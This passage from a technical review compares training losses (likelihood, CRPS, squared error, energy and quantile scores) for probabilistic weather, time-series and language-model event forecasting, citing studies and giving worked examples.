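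The extreme value model has the lowest CRPS every time, even though it is the only one of the three that was not trained on the CRPS. Choosing a suitable distribution apparently mattered more than matching the training score to the evaluation score. But the comparison does not separate the effect of the loss from that of the distribution. In Germany, for example, the 96% intervals of the extreme value model were 8.2 metres per second wide on average, while those of the truncated normal were 6.4. Some of this difference may come from the heavier tail of the extreme value distribution, and some from the wider forecasts that fitting by likelihood tends to produce.

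### A doubtful result for rainfall

Baran and Nemoda (2015), in *Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model*, fitted the same model by likelihood and by the CRPS. The model forecasts daily rainfall with a gamma distribution shifted to the left, treating all the probability below zero as the chance of a dry day. The data were 20,522 forecasts for the western United States in 2008, and forecasts for ten Hungarian cities from October 2010 to March 2011. Fitting by likelihood did worse than fitting by the CRPS on almost all the scores they considered, so they did not report the values. They add that a likelihood fit obviously cannot beat a CRPS fit on the CRPS, but this is certain only on the training data.

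A mistake in the paper's density formula may have put likelihood at a disadvantage. For wet days, the formula multiplies the shifted gamma density by the probability of rain, which that density already includes. The total probability is therefore less than 100%. If the chance of a dry day is 50%, for example, the total is 75%.

A likelihood fit that used this formula would penalise the model too heavily for a high chance of dry weather. For example, if half of all days were dry and the model could adjust the chance of a dry day freely, the fit would set that chance at one third. The CRPS fit would not have this problem, because the CRPS depends only on the cumulative distribution function, which the paper defines correctly. It is unclear whether the likelihood program contained the same mistake, but without the scores this result deserves little weight.

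### Temperature under three distributions

*Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models* (Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues, 2018) provides the most informative comparison, varying the loss and the distribution separately. The study used the 50-member European ensemble from 2011 to 2016 to forecast temperature 6 to 96 hours ahead at 11 sites in Austria, Germany, Italy and Switzerland. Each combination of site and lead time had its own regression, for a total of 311 regressions with almost 1,900 days of data each.

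Each regression used a normal, a logistic or a Student t distribution, with the Student t's degrees of freedom estimated from the data. The centre of the distribution was always a linear function of the ensemble mean plus an annual cycle, and the logarithm of the scale was a linear function of the logarithm of the ensemble's standard deviation. Each model was fitted by likelihood and, separately, by CRPS.

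For testing, they split the days at random into ten groups and predicted each group from the other nine. This tests the model under the same conditions as in training, which is easier than forecasting the following year.

Gebetsberger and colleagues examined one Alpine site in detail. With the normal distribution, the CRPS fit gave narrower 90% intervals than the likelihood fit at every lead time. At some lead times, the likelihood intervals contained more than 90% of the outcomes and the CRPS intervals contained less than 90%. They also plotted a histogram of F(y), the forecast's cumulative probability at the outcome, which is flat for calibrated forecasts. The likelihood fit's histogram had a hump in the middle because too many outcomes fell near the centre of the forecast. The CRPS fit's histogram had a smaller hump but also a peak near each end, because too many outcomes fell in the forecast's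 tails, and they call this a W shape.

With the Student t distribution, the two losses gave almost the same forecasts, and the example histogram for 24 hours ahead was nearly flat for both. Across all sites, models fitted by one loss scored better on that loss than models fitted by the other, as expected. The table gives the share of the 311 regressions in which a heavier-tailed distribution scored better than a normal one fitted by the same loss.

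| Distribution | Fitted by | Better CRPS | Better log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | CRPS | 59% | 84% |
| Logistic | Likelihood | 76% | 82% |
| Student t | CRPS | 80% | 93% |
| Student t | Likelihood | 86% | 97% |

The heavier tails improved the CRPS more often when the model was fitted by likelihood. This makes sense because the normal model fitted by likelihood was too wide in the middle, where the CRPS is most sensitive. The percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because regressions for neighbouring lead times at one site cover largely the same weather.

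The Student t, the most flexible distribution, was not always the best calibrated. At 18 hours ahead, with all sites pooled, the logistic forecasts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the Student t forecasts had slightly too much probability in their tails. Gebetsberger and colleagues suspect that the degrees of freedom should vary with the season instead of staying constant.

Fitting by likelihood also still gave slightly heavier tails than fitting by the CRPS. The median estimate of the degrees of freedom was about 9 with likelihood and 11 with the CRPS. This parameter has only a small effect on most of the forecast distribution, so the forecasts could remain very similar.

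### Simulated temperatures

To check their explanation, Gebetsberger and colleagues simulated 5,000 forecasts that resembled those for the Alpine site. They drew the outcomes from logistic distributions whose centre and scale depended on the ensemble, then fitted normal and logistic models using each loss. They repeated this 1,000 times.

With the normal model, both losses typically recovered the coefficients of the centre and the effect of the ensemble's spread, but likelihood gave a larger overall scale. The paper correctly attributes this to likelihood's heavier penalty for extreme outcomes, but it does not mean that likelihood overstated the standard deviation. The standard deviation of a logistic distribution is 1.81 times its scale parameter, and a normal model fitted by likelihood converges to exactly this value. Solving the corresponding equation for the CRPS gives 1.70, about 6%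 too low. The next table shows the forecast interval coverage that each value implies.

| Forecast interval | Outcomes inside, likelihood fit | Outcomes inside, CRPS fit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| 66% | 69.9% | 67.0% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 97.5% |

As at the Alpine site, the likelihood intervals contain too many outcomes near the centre, the two fits' 90% intervals err in opposite directions, and both fits leave too many outcomes in the far tails. These errors barely change the average scores. Both normal fits have an expected CRPS within 0.2% of the true distribution's. For outcomes with a scale parameter of 1, the expected log score is 2.014 for the likelihood fit, 2.019 for the CRPS fit and 2.000 for the true distribution. Replacing the CRPS fit with the likelihood fit therefore improves the log score by 0.005, and replacing the likelihood fit with the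 true distribution improves it by a further 0.014, about three times as much.

With the logistic model, the CRPS and likelihood fits both recovered the true coefficients, and the difference between their calibration histograms disappeared as the sample grew from 5,000 to 50,000. The likelihood estimates varied slightly less. The advantage is small because the two losses have very similar gradients in a logistic model. For the centre, the CRPS gradient is 1 − 2F(y), and the likelihood gradient is the same expression divided by the scale. If all cases are equally noisy, both fits therefore estimate the centre with the same precision, and the CRPS has an efficiency of 0.92 for the scale, compared with 0.81 in a normal model. In this simulation the noise varied between cases, and by the formulas for unequal noise, this makes the standard errors for the coefficients of the centre about 17% larger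 in the CRPS fit than in the likelihood fit.

They also tested the opposite mistake by fitting a logistic model to normally distributed outcomes. The two fits again differed most in the tails, but this time fewer outcomes fell there than the model predicted.

### Does a gap mean that the distribution is wrong?

Gebetsberger and colleagues conclude that neither loss is better in general, and that a difference between the two fits is a sign that the model is misspecified. The theory supports them, provided the difference is larger than chance would produce.

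In a correct model, likelihood is already as precise as possible in large samples, so averaging its estimate with the CRPS estimate cannot improve it. It follows that the variance of the difference between the two estimates equals the CRPS variance minus the likelihood variance. Economists use the same fact in the Hausman test. For the standard deviation of a normal model, the earlier formulas give

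variance of the difference ≈ (0.619 − 0.5) σ²/n = 0.119 σ²/n,

which is a standard error of 0.345σ/√n. Each of the temperature regressions had about 1,700 training days, so the standard error is 0.8% of σ, and a gap of more than 2% would be suspicious. The 6% gap that logistic outcomes produce would exceed two standard errors about half the time with only 120 independent cases.

This changes how to interpret Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir's finding that their two fits differed by less than two standard errors of the likelihood estimates. When the CRPS has an efficiency above one half, the difference between the estimates has a smaller standard error than the likelihood estimate. For the standard deviation of a normal model, the standard error of the difference is about half that of the likelihood estimate, so a gap of nearly two likelihood standard errors would be strong evidence against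 the model. For the shape parameter of an extreme value distribution, which the CRPS estimates less precisely, the standard error of the difference could be larger than that of the likelihood estimate.

Dependence between cases can determine whether a difference between two fits is statistically significant. In Gneiting and colleagues' temperature forecasts, the intervals from the CRPS fit were 8% narrower than those from the likelihood fit, and each fit used about 22,000 observations. If these were all independent, the difference would be about 36 standard errors. If all the observations from one day counted as a single case, it would be only 1.5. The correct figure must lie between these, so the test needs standard errors that account for the weather that observations share.

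Even a clear gap between the two fits does not show which part of the model is wrong. In the pressure forecasts, the main fault was the formula for the variance. A missing covariate can have the same effect as heavy tails. In the earlier contaminated data, the gap would disappear if a covariate identified the noisy cases, because the outcomes within each group are normal. Gebetsberger, Stauffer and colleagues (2019) later questioned the normal assumption for temperature regressions with few covariates. A heavier-tailed distribution improves the forecasts in such cases, but finding the missing covariate would improve them more, since the forecaster would then know which days are hard to predict.

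Agreement between the fits also does not show that the distribution is right. Heavy and light tails push the two fits apart in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel. For example, if 96% of forecast errors are spread evenly between −1.73 and 1.73, and the other 4% come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3, both losses give a normal model a standard deviation of 1.15. Under this model, the chance of an error beyond ±5 is about 1 in 70,000, but the true chance is about 1 in 260. Checking the calibration directly would reveal the mistake, because the model's 50% interval would contain only 44% of outcomes.

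## Evidence from training neural forecasting models

The regressions in the last section had a few parameters and corrected the output of a physical weather model. Neural networks can replace the physical model and produce forecasts that each cover the whole globe. The effect of the training loss is visible in their forecast maps.

### Why squared error blurs a weather map

The first successful neural weather models produced a single map for each forecast time, and developers mostly trained them on squared error. The best forecast under squared error is the average of all the maps that could follow from today's weather. The possible maps for tomorrow are similar, so their average resembles them, but the possible maps for ten days ahead differ widely, so their average is smoother than any of them.

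Suppose a storm is certain to arrive, but its position is uncertain by 400 km (one standard deviation) in each direction. On the pressure map, the storm is a round, bell-shaped dip 30 hectopascals deep with a standard deviation of 300 km. The average of the possible maps is then a dip with a standard deviation of √(300² + 400²) = 500 km and a depth of 30 × (300/500)² = 10.8 hectopascals. This average map has the lowest expected squared error, even though no storm that could occur looks like it. The table gives that error for four forecasts, summed over the map and divided by the error of a map without a storm.

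| Forecast map | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| No storm | 1.00 |
| Full-strength storm at the most likely position | 0.94 |
| Full-strength storm at a random plausible position | 1.28 |
| Average of all possible maps | 0.64 |

Squared error penalizes a realistic storm in the wrong place twice, once where the forecast put it and once where it went. A forecast that shows one plausible scenario therefore scores worse than one that leaves the storm out. Bonev and colleagues point out that blurring a forecast easily improves its squared-error score but makes the forecast useless in practice.

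Small features disappear first. If the position of a wave with wavelength λ is uncertain by a standard deviation d, averaging multiplies its height by exp(−2π²d²/λ²). With d = 400 km, a wave 4,000 km long keeps 82% of its height and one 1,000 km long keeps 4%. Researchers detect blurring with a map's power spectrum, which gives the variation at each wavelength. A blurred map has too little variation at short wavelengths.

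The average map is still the right forecast for someone who needs the expected pressure at one place. It fails when the user calculates something else from it. If the wind is equally likely to blow at 10 metres per second from the east or the west, the average wind is zero, and a wind farm operator relying on that average would expect no power.

### Training an ensemble with the CRPS

A network that takes random noise as an extra input can produce an ensemble of weather maps. Developers train it on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), averaged over every variable and location. The score subtracts a term for the spread among members, which would be zero for identical blurred maps. Members with full-strength storms in different positions give the correct distribution of pressure at every point, so they achieve the lowest expected loss.

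The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) trained AIFS-CRPS this way, using the almost fair CRPS. In the 2024 paper that introduced it, the model beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on most variables and lead times in the medium range, up to about two weeks. ECMWF now runs a later version operationally. According to Lang and colleagues, the later version's loss also scores the forecasts separately at several spatial scales.

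In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) trained Google DeepMind's model FGN on the fair CRPS with two members. They compared it with GenCast, DeepMind's earlier diffusion model, which turns random noise into a weather map over many steps. On weather from 2023, FGN's CRPS was lower than GenCast's for 99.9% of the combinations of variable, height and lead time, and 6.5% lower on average. The average of its members also had a 5.8% lower root-mean-square error. FGN makes each forecast step in a single pass, so it is eight times faster than GenCast.

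These figures compare two systems that differ in more than their training loss. FGN combines four networks of about 180 million parameters each, while GenCast is a single network with 57 million. FGN also forecasts in steps of 6 hours instead of 12, and its developers trained it on sequences of up to eight steps. Alet and colleagues tested smaller versions to see how much these changes contributed.

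| Version of FGN | Average CRPS improvement over GenCast |
|---|---|
| One network of GenCast's size, 12-hour steps, trained on single steps | 2.7% |
| The same, trained on sequences of up to eight steps | 4.0% |
| Full system | 6.5% |

More than half of the headline improvement therefore came from changes other than the training method. The remaining 2.7% is a reasonably fair measure of the difference between CRPS training and diffusion, because the two networks are very similar. It favours FGN in one way, since the CRPS is the score FGN was fitted to.

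FourCastNet 3, from Nvidia, shows that CRPS training also works with a very different architecture, built from convolutions on a sphere. In tests on weather from 2020, Bonev and colleagues found that it beat ECMWF's physical ensemble and nearly matched GenCast. A 15-day forecast takes one minute on a single graphics processor, compared with about eight minutes for GenCast on different hardware. Because the two models differ in architecture and training data as well as loss, their similar results do not show which loss is better.

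### Squared-error baselines and starting data

*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) compares several of these systems on one public benchmark. The Sonny-ENS model combines three small networks with 69 million parameters each. Its only source of noise is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. On 2022 weather, its CRPS was 8.3% lower than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble, averaged over seven main variables and the first ten days.

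The average of the CRPS-trained ensemble's members also had lower root-mean-square error than GraphCast from the fourth day onwards in tests on 2020, even though GraphCast was trained on squared error. This is likely because averaging many simulated futures gives a better estimate of the mean at long range than running one smoothed map forward. The two models also differ in architecture and resolution, so the result is only suggestive evidence about the effect of the loss.

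Squared error can still be useful early in training. Cheon first trained a single-forecast network on root-mean-square error, which took about 60% of the total computing time, and then switched to the CRPS. The whole process took 2.7 days on one A40 graphics processor, compared with 896 processor-days on the much faster H100 for AIFS-CRPS.

The benchmark also shows that comparing systems that start from different data can mislead. On 2020 weather, Sonny-ENS started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that also served as the truth in scoring. Its CRPS was 5.2% lower than that of the operational version of GenCast, which starts from real-time estimates. When GenCast also started from ERA5, its CRPS was 2.8% lower than that of Sonny-ENS. Sonny-ENS's CRPS on the first day rose by 9% to 14% when Cheon started it from real-time estimates too. The starting data can therefore change CRPS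 by more than the 2.7% difference between CRPS training and diffusion in the small version of FGN.

### Realistic maps from a loss for single locations

FGN's loss averages scores computed separately at each location, so it does not directly measure whether neighbouring places have compatible weather. Yet FGN's ensemble members look like real weather maps. To check this, Alet and colleagues scored averages and maxima over regions between 120 and 3,828 km across. FGN's CRPS was 8.7% lower than GenCast's for the averages and 7.5% lower for the maxima, although GenCast's training loss covers the whole map jointly.

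They attribute this to the way noise enters the network. At each step, every member receives just 32 random numbers, which the network uses to adjust its internal calculations in the same way everywhere on the globe. One forecast step contains 87 million values, which cannot all vary independently if only 32 numbers are random.

An example with two towns shows why sharing noise helps but is not enough. Suppose both temperatures are standard normal, with a correlation of 0.8. If each town has its own noise, the network can reach the lowest possible CRPS with a correlation of zero. With one shared random number ε, the simplest solution is to output ε for both towns, which gives a correlation of 1, much closer to the true value. But outputting ε for one town and −ε for the other gives a correlation of −1 and the same loss. With two shared numbers, the network can output ε₁ for one town and rε₁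 + √(1 − r²)ε₂ for the other, and the loss is the same for every correlation r.

The shared weights probably explain the rest. Two neighbouring towns have similar weather in the input map, and the network applies the same weights and the same noise to both, so similar outputs are easier to learn than opposite ones. Alet and colleagues call their own account speculation and say it guarantees nothing.

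Training on several steps in a row probably helps too. An ensemble member with an impossible pattern after six hours tends to give bad forecasts for single locations six hours later, so the later losses depend indirectly on the joint structure. Multi-step training cannot be the whole explanation, because the small version of FGN trained on single steps also generally beat GenCast on regional averages and maxima.

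Dropout, like a small noise input, can produce realistic maps. Cheon found that dropout disturbed the forecasts mainly in the tropics, but that the ensemble then spread out most in the mid-latitude storm tracks. The map of the growth in spread had a correlation of 0.91 with a standard measure of atmospheric instability. After a few days, much of the pattern in the spread seems to come from the weather dynamics the network has learned, whatever the original noise looked like.

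Some artefacts remain. FGN's humidity forecasts at high altitude can show a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the grid inside the network. Alet and colleagues suspect that FGN's 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, which would make nearby places vary together when they should not. By day ten, Sonny-ENS has 31% too much variation at the smallest scales in some fields. Bonev and colleagues report a similar excess in AIFS-CRPS and GenCast, so training by diffusion, as GenCast does, does not avoid the problem.

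To prevent this, FourCastNet 3 has a second CRPS term for the strength of the variation at each wavelength. After 15 days, the power in its forecast maps is still within about 20% of the reference at every wavelength. Such a term depends on the height of each wave but not on its position, so a correct spectrum does not by itself show that storms and fronts have realistic shapes.

### One weather model under several proper scores

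Lang and colleagues trained one architecture with different losses, which removed other differences between systems. They used the design of AIFS-CRPS on a coarser grid of about one degree, trained it on weather from 1979 to 2020, and tested eight-member ensembles on 2022. One version minimised the almost fair CRPS at each location. Another minimised the energy score of the whole map, computed separately for each variable. A third minimised the energy score of each location together with its 16 nearest neighbours, plus the whole-map score with a small weight.

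The versions showed no noticeable difference in skill outside the tropics. In the tropics, the neighbourhood version was somewhat better and the whole-map version somewhat worse. Judging the forecasts by either form of the energy score instead of the CRPS did not change the ranking. Matching the training score to the evaluation score therefore brought no visible advantage in this experiment.

They then trained a smaller model with twelve different losses and compared the power spectra of the forecasts. The ordinary CRPS and the whole-map energy score both controlled small-scale variation poorly. The energy score is a joint score, but it depends on the overall distance between two maps, which is dominated by large-scale differences. If typical differences are 1 at large scales and 0.1 at small scales, the total distance is √(1² + 0.1²) = 1.005. Removing all the small-scale variation would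 change it by only half a percent.

The losses that worked better have a separate term for small scales. One method smooths each map to different degrees, takes the differences between the smoothed versions, and scores each difference separately. In the example above, the small scales would contribute 0.1 out of 1.1, or 9%, and developers can raise this share with a weight. Other losses scored the differences between neighbouring locations or the strength of each wavelength. All of these losses made the maps more realistic.

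The weights mattered at least as much as the type of loss. Simply adding a term for each wavelength helped less than the multi-scale loss, but the two gave very similar spectra once Lang and colleagues also weighted the wavelength bands. They set these weights roughly, without tuning. A few losses overcorrected and left too little small-scale variation early in the forecast.

This is the best-controlled comparison of losses for global weather models, but it covers only the CRPS, the energy score and their relatives, and leaves out squared error and the log score. Lang and colleagues also warn that larger models or longer training could reduce the differences, and that finer grids could change the conclusions.

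### CRPS training against diffusion on a shared backbone

Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, compared CRPS training with diffusion and a stochastic interpolant, two methods that generate a map in many small steps. The interpolant gradually transforms the current weather into the change over the next six hours.

Both of these methods use squared error as their training loss, but they avoid the blurring it causes in one-step forecasts because they build each forecast in many small steps. In diffusion, the network is trained to predict a true map from a copy with noise added. When the noise is strong, the best prediction is a blurred average of the plausible originals. The generating process moves only a small way towards that average before the network predicts again. As the noise decreases, fewer originals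 are plausible, and the average approaches a single sharp map.

Kossaifi and colleagues tested all three methods from 28 starting dates in 2020, with 56 members per forecast. All three clearly beat ECMWF's physical ensemble. The table compares them with GenCast.

| Training method | Result against GenCast | Seconds per forecast step |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic interpolant | Better for about seven days, then no clear difference | 94 |
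| Diffusion | Similar, but worse for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface | 88 |
| CRPS | Worse for the first two days, better around days 8 to 10 | 3.3 |

No method was best at every lead time. The comparison was also uneven, because the CRPS network had 3.3 billion parameters and six training cycles, while the others had 2.4 billion and three. The CRPS network's loss also included a term for the strength of each wavelength. The network's clearest advantage was that it was nearly thirty times faster than the others.

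The CRPS ensemble's members were too close together. Kossaifi and colleagues suggest that training pulls the members towards the outcome more strongly than it pushes them apart. That cannot be a general property of the score, since the expected fair CRPS is lowest at the correct spread. FGN and Sonny-ENS also use the fair CRPS, and their spread closely matches their errors. Both were trained on sequences of several steps and this model was not, so the lack of multi-step training is a more likely explanation.

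### Squared error, log score and energy score for cloud properties

Franzoni, Bülte and colleagues (2026) included both squared error and the log score in a comparison on a different problem. In *Using Distributional Regression Networks to Retrieve Cloud Properties from Solar Satellite Channels*, they estimated five properties of clouds, such as their thickness and the share of ice, from the sunlight they reflect. These estimates are uncertain because different clouds can look the same from space. They simulated the satellite images from one month of output from a German weather model, which gave them 25 million training points with known answers.

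The network output one number for each property when trained with squared error, and a joint normal distribution for all five when trained with the log score or the energy score. Franzoni and colleagues trained each version both on exact inputs and on inputs with realistic measurement noise added.

With noisy inputs, the mean forecast from the network trained on the energy score, a distributional loss, had a root-mean-square error 5% to 8% lower than that of the network trained on squared error. With exact inputs, the advantage was small. Minimising squared error leads directly to the mean, so it would be expected to do better on this measure given unlimited data and perfect optimisation. In practice it may do worse because it gives the noisiest cases too much influence, as in the earlier example with two instruments.

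Training on the log score was unstable, because the network sometimes predicted very small variances. The resulting network had a worse energy score and a worse root-mean-square error than the one trained on the energy score. The data may have caused part of the problem. For a cloud made entirely of liquid water, the ice share is exactly zero, and Franzoni and colleagues also set the size of its ice particles to zero. If the network can recognise such clouds, it can lower the log score without limit by shrinking the variance around zero. A model that allowed for exact zeros would be a fairer test of training on the log score.

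They split the points at random, so neighbouring points from the same cloud can be in both the training and the test data. This should affect all three losses similarly, but it makes the test a poor guide to performance in another season.

### Log score and CRPS over long simulations

*Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* isolates the effect of the loss more strictly by changing only the training objective and keeping the network and its starting weights the same. The network predicts how a physical system moves over one short time step. Longer forecasts are made by feeding each prediction back in as the next input, so errors accumulate.

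Researchers can train such a model either by giving it the true state before every step or by letting it run on its own predictions for many steps and scoring the whole path. The second method is closer to how people will use the model, but it makes the gradients much harder to control. In a chaotic system, the effect of a small change in the network's weights grows exponentially along the path. The gradient at a late step is this effect multiplied by the gradient of the score.

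The bounded gradient of the CRPS is useful here. In the earlier example of a bad starting point, the log score's gradient with respect to the mean was about 1,000 times larger than that of the CRPS. This difference can determine whether training works at all when it is multiplied by an effect that is already growing exponentially.

The benchmark had 18 simulated systems, 13 of them chaotic. When the model trained on its own predictions, the log score gave infinite or undefined gradients on all the chaotic systems, while the CRPS gradients stayed finite on every system. But the bound applies only to the score, so the CRPS slows the growth of the gradients without guaranteeing that they stay small.

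The researchers also used recordings from a one-wheeled balancing robot. The table gives median results, with the one-step scores summed over the robot's state variables.

| Training | Log score, one step | CRPS, one step | Error after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, true states | −8.30 | 0.340 | 0.403 |
| CRPS, true states | −10.68 | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| Log score, own predictions | −8.01 | 0.363 | 0.031 |
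| CRPS, own predictions | −0.66 | 0.411 | 0.021 |

Training the model on its own predictions instead of on true states reduced the long-range error by about 90% under either score. Replacing the log score with the CRPS had a much smaller effect, reducing the error by half when training on true states and by a third when training on the model's own predictions. The CRPS also allowed longer training paths. Forecasts remained stable for paths of up to 100 steps, the longest the researchers tried, whereas with the log score they diverged for paths longer than 40 steps.

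The CRPS-trained model with the best long-range forecasts had the worst one-step log score. In a quarter of cases its score was above 43, compared with 5.6 for the corresponding model trained on the log score, which suggests that the CRPS-trained model's one-step distributions were much too narrow. On several of the simulated systems, its forecast ranges also contained the true path less often than those of a rival method. A user who needs reliable ranges would have to correct them separately.

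The log score was also at a disadvantage in this experiment. Uncertainty in a chaotic system grows roughly exponentially at first, but the training objective let the variance grow only linearly. The model therefore assigned far too little probability to large errors, which is the mistake the log score penalises most severely. A better formula for the variance might have narrowed the gap.

### The case for likelihood with a flexible distribution

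In *On the Benefits of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Regression and Forecasting*, Awasthi, Das and colleagues (2021) argue for fitting a flexible distribution by maximum likelihood and then calculating from it the best forecast under the evaluation metric, rather than training on that metric directly.

For example, suppose the fitted distribution for next week's sales is log-normal, with a median of 100 units and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. The best forecast under squared error is the mean, 113. Under absolute error it is the median, 100. Under percentage error, which divides each miss by the actual sales, it is 78, because misses count for more when sales are low. One fitted model gives all three forecasts, whereas training directly on the metric requires a separate model for each.

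Like Hansen and Dumitrescu's likelihood approach, this approach depends on the fitted distribution being right. To make that more likely, Awasthi and colleagues use a mixture of a point mass at zero, a negative binomial distribution and a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution, which can describe both products that often sell nothing and those with occasional very large orders. They prove that, under certain conditions, the likelihood approach is competitive with any other estimator for the chosen metric. For Poisson and Pareto regression, they also derive better error bounds for it than for training directly on the metric. It performed well across several metrics on retail sales and other data sets.

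This argument is strong when a flexible density is available, as it usually is for a single number. It is much harder to apply to FGN, which generates 87 million related values from 32 random numbers and has no usable density. The instability in the cloud and robot studies does not refute the argument, because both studies used normal distributions, which are far less flexible than the mixture Awasthi and colleagues recommend.

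### What time-series foundation models use

Time-series foundation models are large networks trained on many unrelated series, such as sales, traffic and electricity use, so that they can forecast a new series without further training. Their developers have used squared error, likelihood and quantile losses, and have switched from likelihood to quantile losses in two prominent model families.

Amazon's Chronos (2024) divides the range of possible values into about 4,000 bins and predicts a probability for each, as a language model does for each possible next word. Its loss is the log score of the correct bin. This is close to what Awasthi and colleagues recommend, since probabilities over thousands of bins can represent a distribution of almost any shape. Chronos-Bolt, released later that year, and Chronos-2 (2025) instead output quantiles and minimise the quantile loss. Salesforce also switched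 from maximum likelihood with a mixture of several distributions in the first Moirai (2024) to a quantile loss in Moirai 2.0 (2025).

As shown earlier, the quantile loss averaged over evenly spaced levels approximates half the CRPS, so both families have in effect moved from the log score to the CRPS. With this loss, a network can output all the quantiles for many future dates at once, whereas the original Chronos had to simulate many paths one value at a time. The training loss also now resembles the evaluation score, because GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark for these models, scores probabilistic forecasts by an average quantile loss.

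The newer models' better results are weak evidence that the loss itself improves forecasts. Chronos-Bolt also groups the input values into blocks and predicts many steps at once, so its gains over Chronos have several possible causes. Moirai 2.0's developers tested their changes separately. They credit most of the improvement to a simpler network that reads the series in one direction, together with a method for long forecasts that feeds several predicted quantiles back into the model. That method requires quantile outputs, so even this test does not fully separate the effects of the loss from those of the way the model produces forecasts.

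Google's first TimesFM (2023) minimised squared error, although two of its developers, Das and Sen, had written the 2021 paper favouring likelihood. Later versions added quantile forecasts. Datadog's Toto (2025), built for monitoring computer systems, kept maximum likelihood with a mixture of Student t distributions and added a loss that limits the influence of outliers. Such a mixture gives a probability to every extreme value, while a model trained on quantiles from 10% to 90% does not specify the shape of the distribution below the 10% quantile or above the 90% quantile. Chronos-2 partly addresses this by including the 1% and 99% quantiles.

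## Evidence from training language models to forecast events

For yes-or-no events, squared error is strictly proper, so it has the same optimum as the log score and the other strictly proper rules that researchers use to train language models to forecast events. Any difference between models trained with these rules must come from the training process, and one common training method removes propriety entirely.

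### From dated news to a reward

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up. One of its questions asks whether Russia and Ukraine will sign a formal ceasefire before 1 March 2026. The model receives the question, the exact conditions for a "yes", and summaries of ten news articles published before the forecast date of 3 December 2025. It writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. By the time of training, a separate system has worked out the outcome from later news, which the model does not see. The reward is the score of the probability alone, not the reasoning, with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

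The weather networks in the last section output numbers, so an optimiser could differentiate the score directly. A language model samples words, and a small change in its weights changes only how likely each answer is, so the score can't be differentiated in the same way. Reinforcement learning instead samples several answers and makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.

A popular method, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Subtracting the average removes much of the noise from some questions being harder than others. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that it does not change the direction of the average update. With K answers in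 the group, it only multiplies the average update by 1 − 1/K.

### How rescaling breaks propriety

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation depends on the outcome, so dividing by it changes how much a "yes" counts relative to a "no", even though it doesn't change which answer scored best.

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model samples two answers, 0.6 and 0.9. The first is closer to the truth.

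| | Event happens (70%) | Event does not happen (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward for 0.6 | −0.16 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Brier reward for 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of 0.9, centred only | +0.075 | −0.225 | −0.015 |
| Advantage of 0.9, rescaled | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

With centring alone, 0.9 correctly has a negative average advantage and 0.6 a positive one. The answer 0.9 wins more often, but each loss is three times as large as each win. Rescaling makes every win and loss the same size, so 0.9 has the higher average advantage because it wins 70% of the time. By the same reasoning, 0.99 would beat 0.9, so training pushes the model towards certainty.

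Larger groups keep more than the sign of the advantage, but the problem remains. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that in a large group, rescaling has the same effect as dividing each outcome's true probability by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome, then normalising again. If the answers cluster tightly around p, this standard deviation is proportional to 1 − p when the event happens and to p when it does not. A model that correctly answers 0.7 is then updated as if the true probability were

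(0.7/0.3) / (0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7) = 0.84.

Once the forecast has moved to 0.84, the apparent target is 0.93, and the target keeps rising towards 1. Switching to another smooth proper score does not help, because propriety requires the gradients for "yes" and "no" to cancel on average at the true probability. This fixes the ratio of the gradients, and the standard deviations have the same ratio. Ye and colleagues note that when the answers are more spread out, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability between options.

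Bereket and Leskovec tested this with 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. A minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities and received the log score as its reward. With rescaling, it learned to answer 1% for every category below one half and 99% for every category above. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies after grouping similar forecasts, was 0.239 with rescaling and 0.002 without. They then trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict the results of gene-editing experiments, and the calibration error was 0.292 with rescaling and 0.036 without. Accuracy, measured as how often the likelier answer was right, hardly differed (67% and 68%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

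Forecasts of real events show the same pattern. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used the Brier reward to train a model with 14 billion parameters on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. With rescaling, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the probability scale, compared with 7.9% without. In their runs without rescaling, some answers became gibberish or a mixture of English and Chinese, so they added penalties to prevent this. Their best system, which combined seven forecasts per question, had a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.151 for the market price.

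### Five rules on the same questions

The 2026 study by Turtel and colleagues is the most direct comparison of scoring rules as rewards. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B separately with each of five rules, centring the rewards but not rescaling them. The 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026. Each run took 200 training steps and sampled eight answers per question.

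Besides the Brier and log scores, they used the spherical score and two members of the beta family. As a reward, the spherical score is the probability given to the outcome, divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²). The beta family starts from a weight function w(q) on the probability scale, proportional to q^(α−1)(1 − q)^(β−1), and sets

- penalty if the event happens = ∫ (1 − q) w(q) dq, with q running from p to 1;
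- penalty if it does not = ∫ q w(q) dq, with q running from 0 to p.

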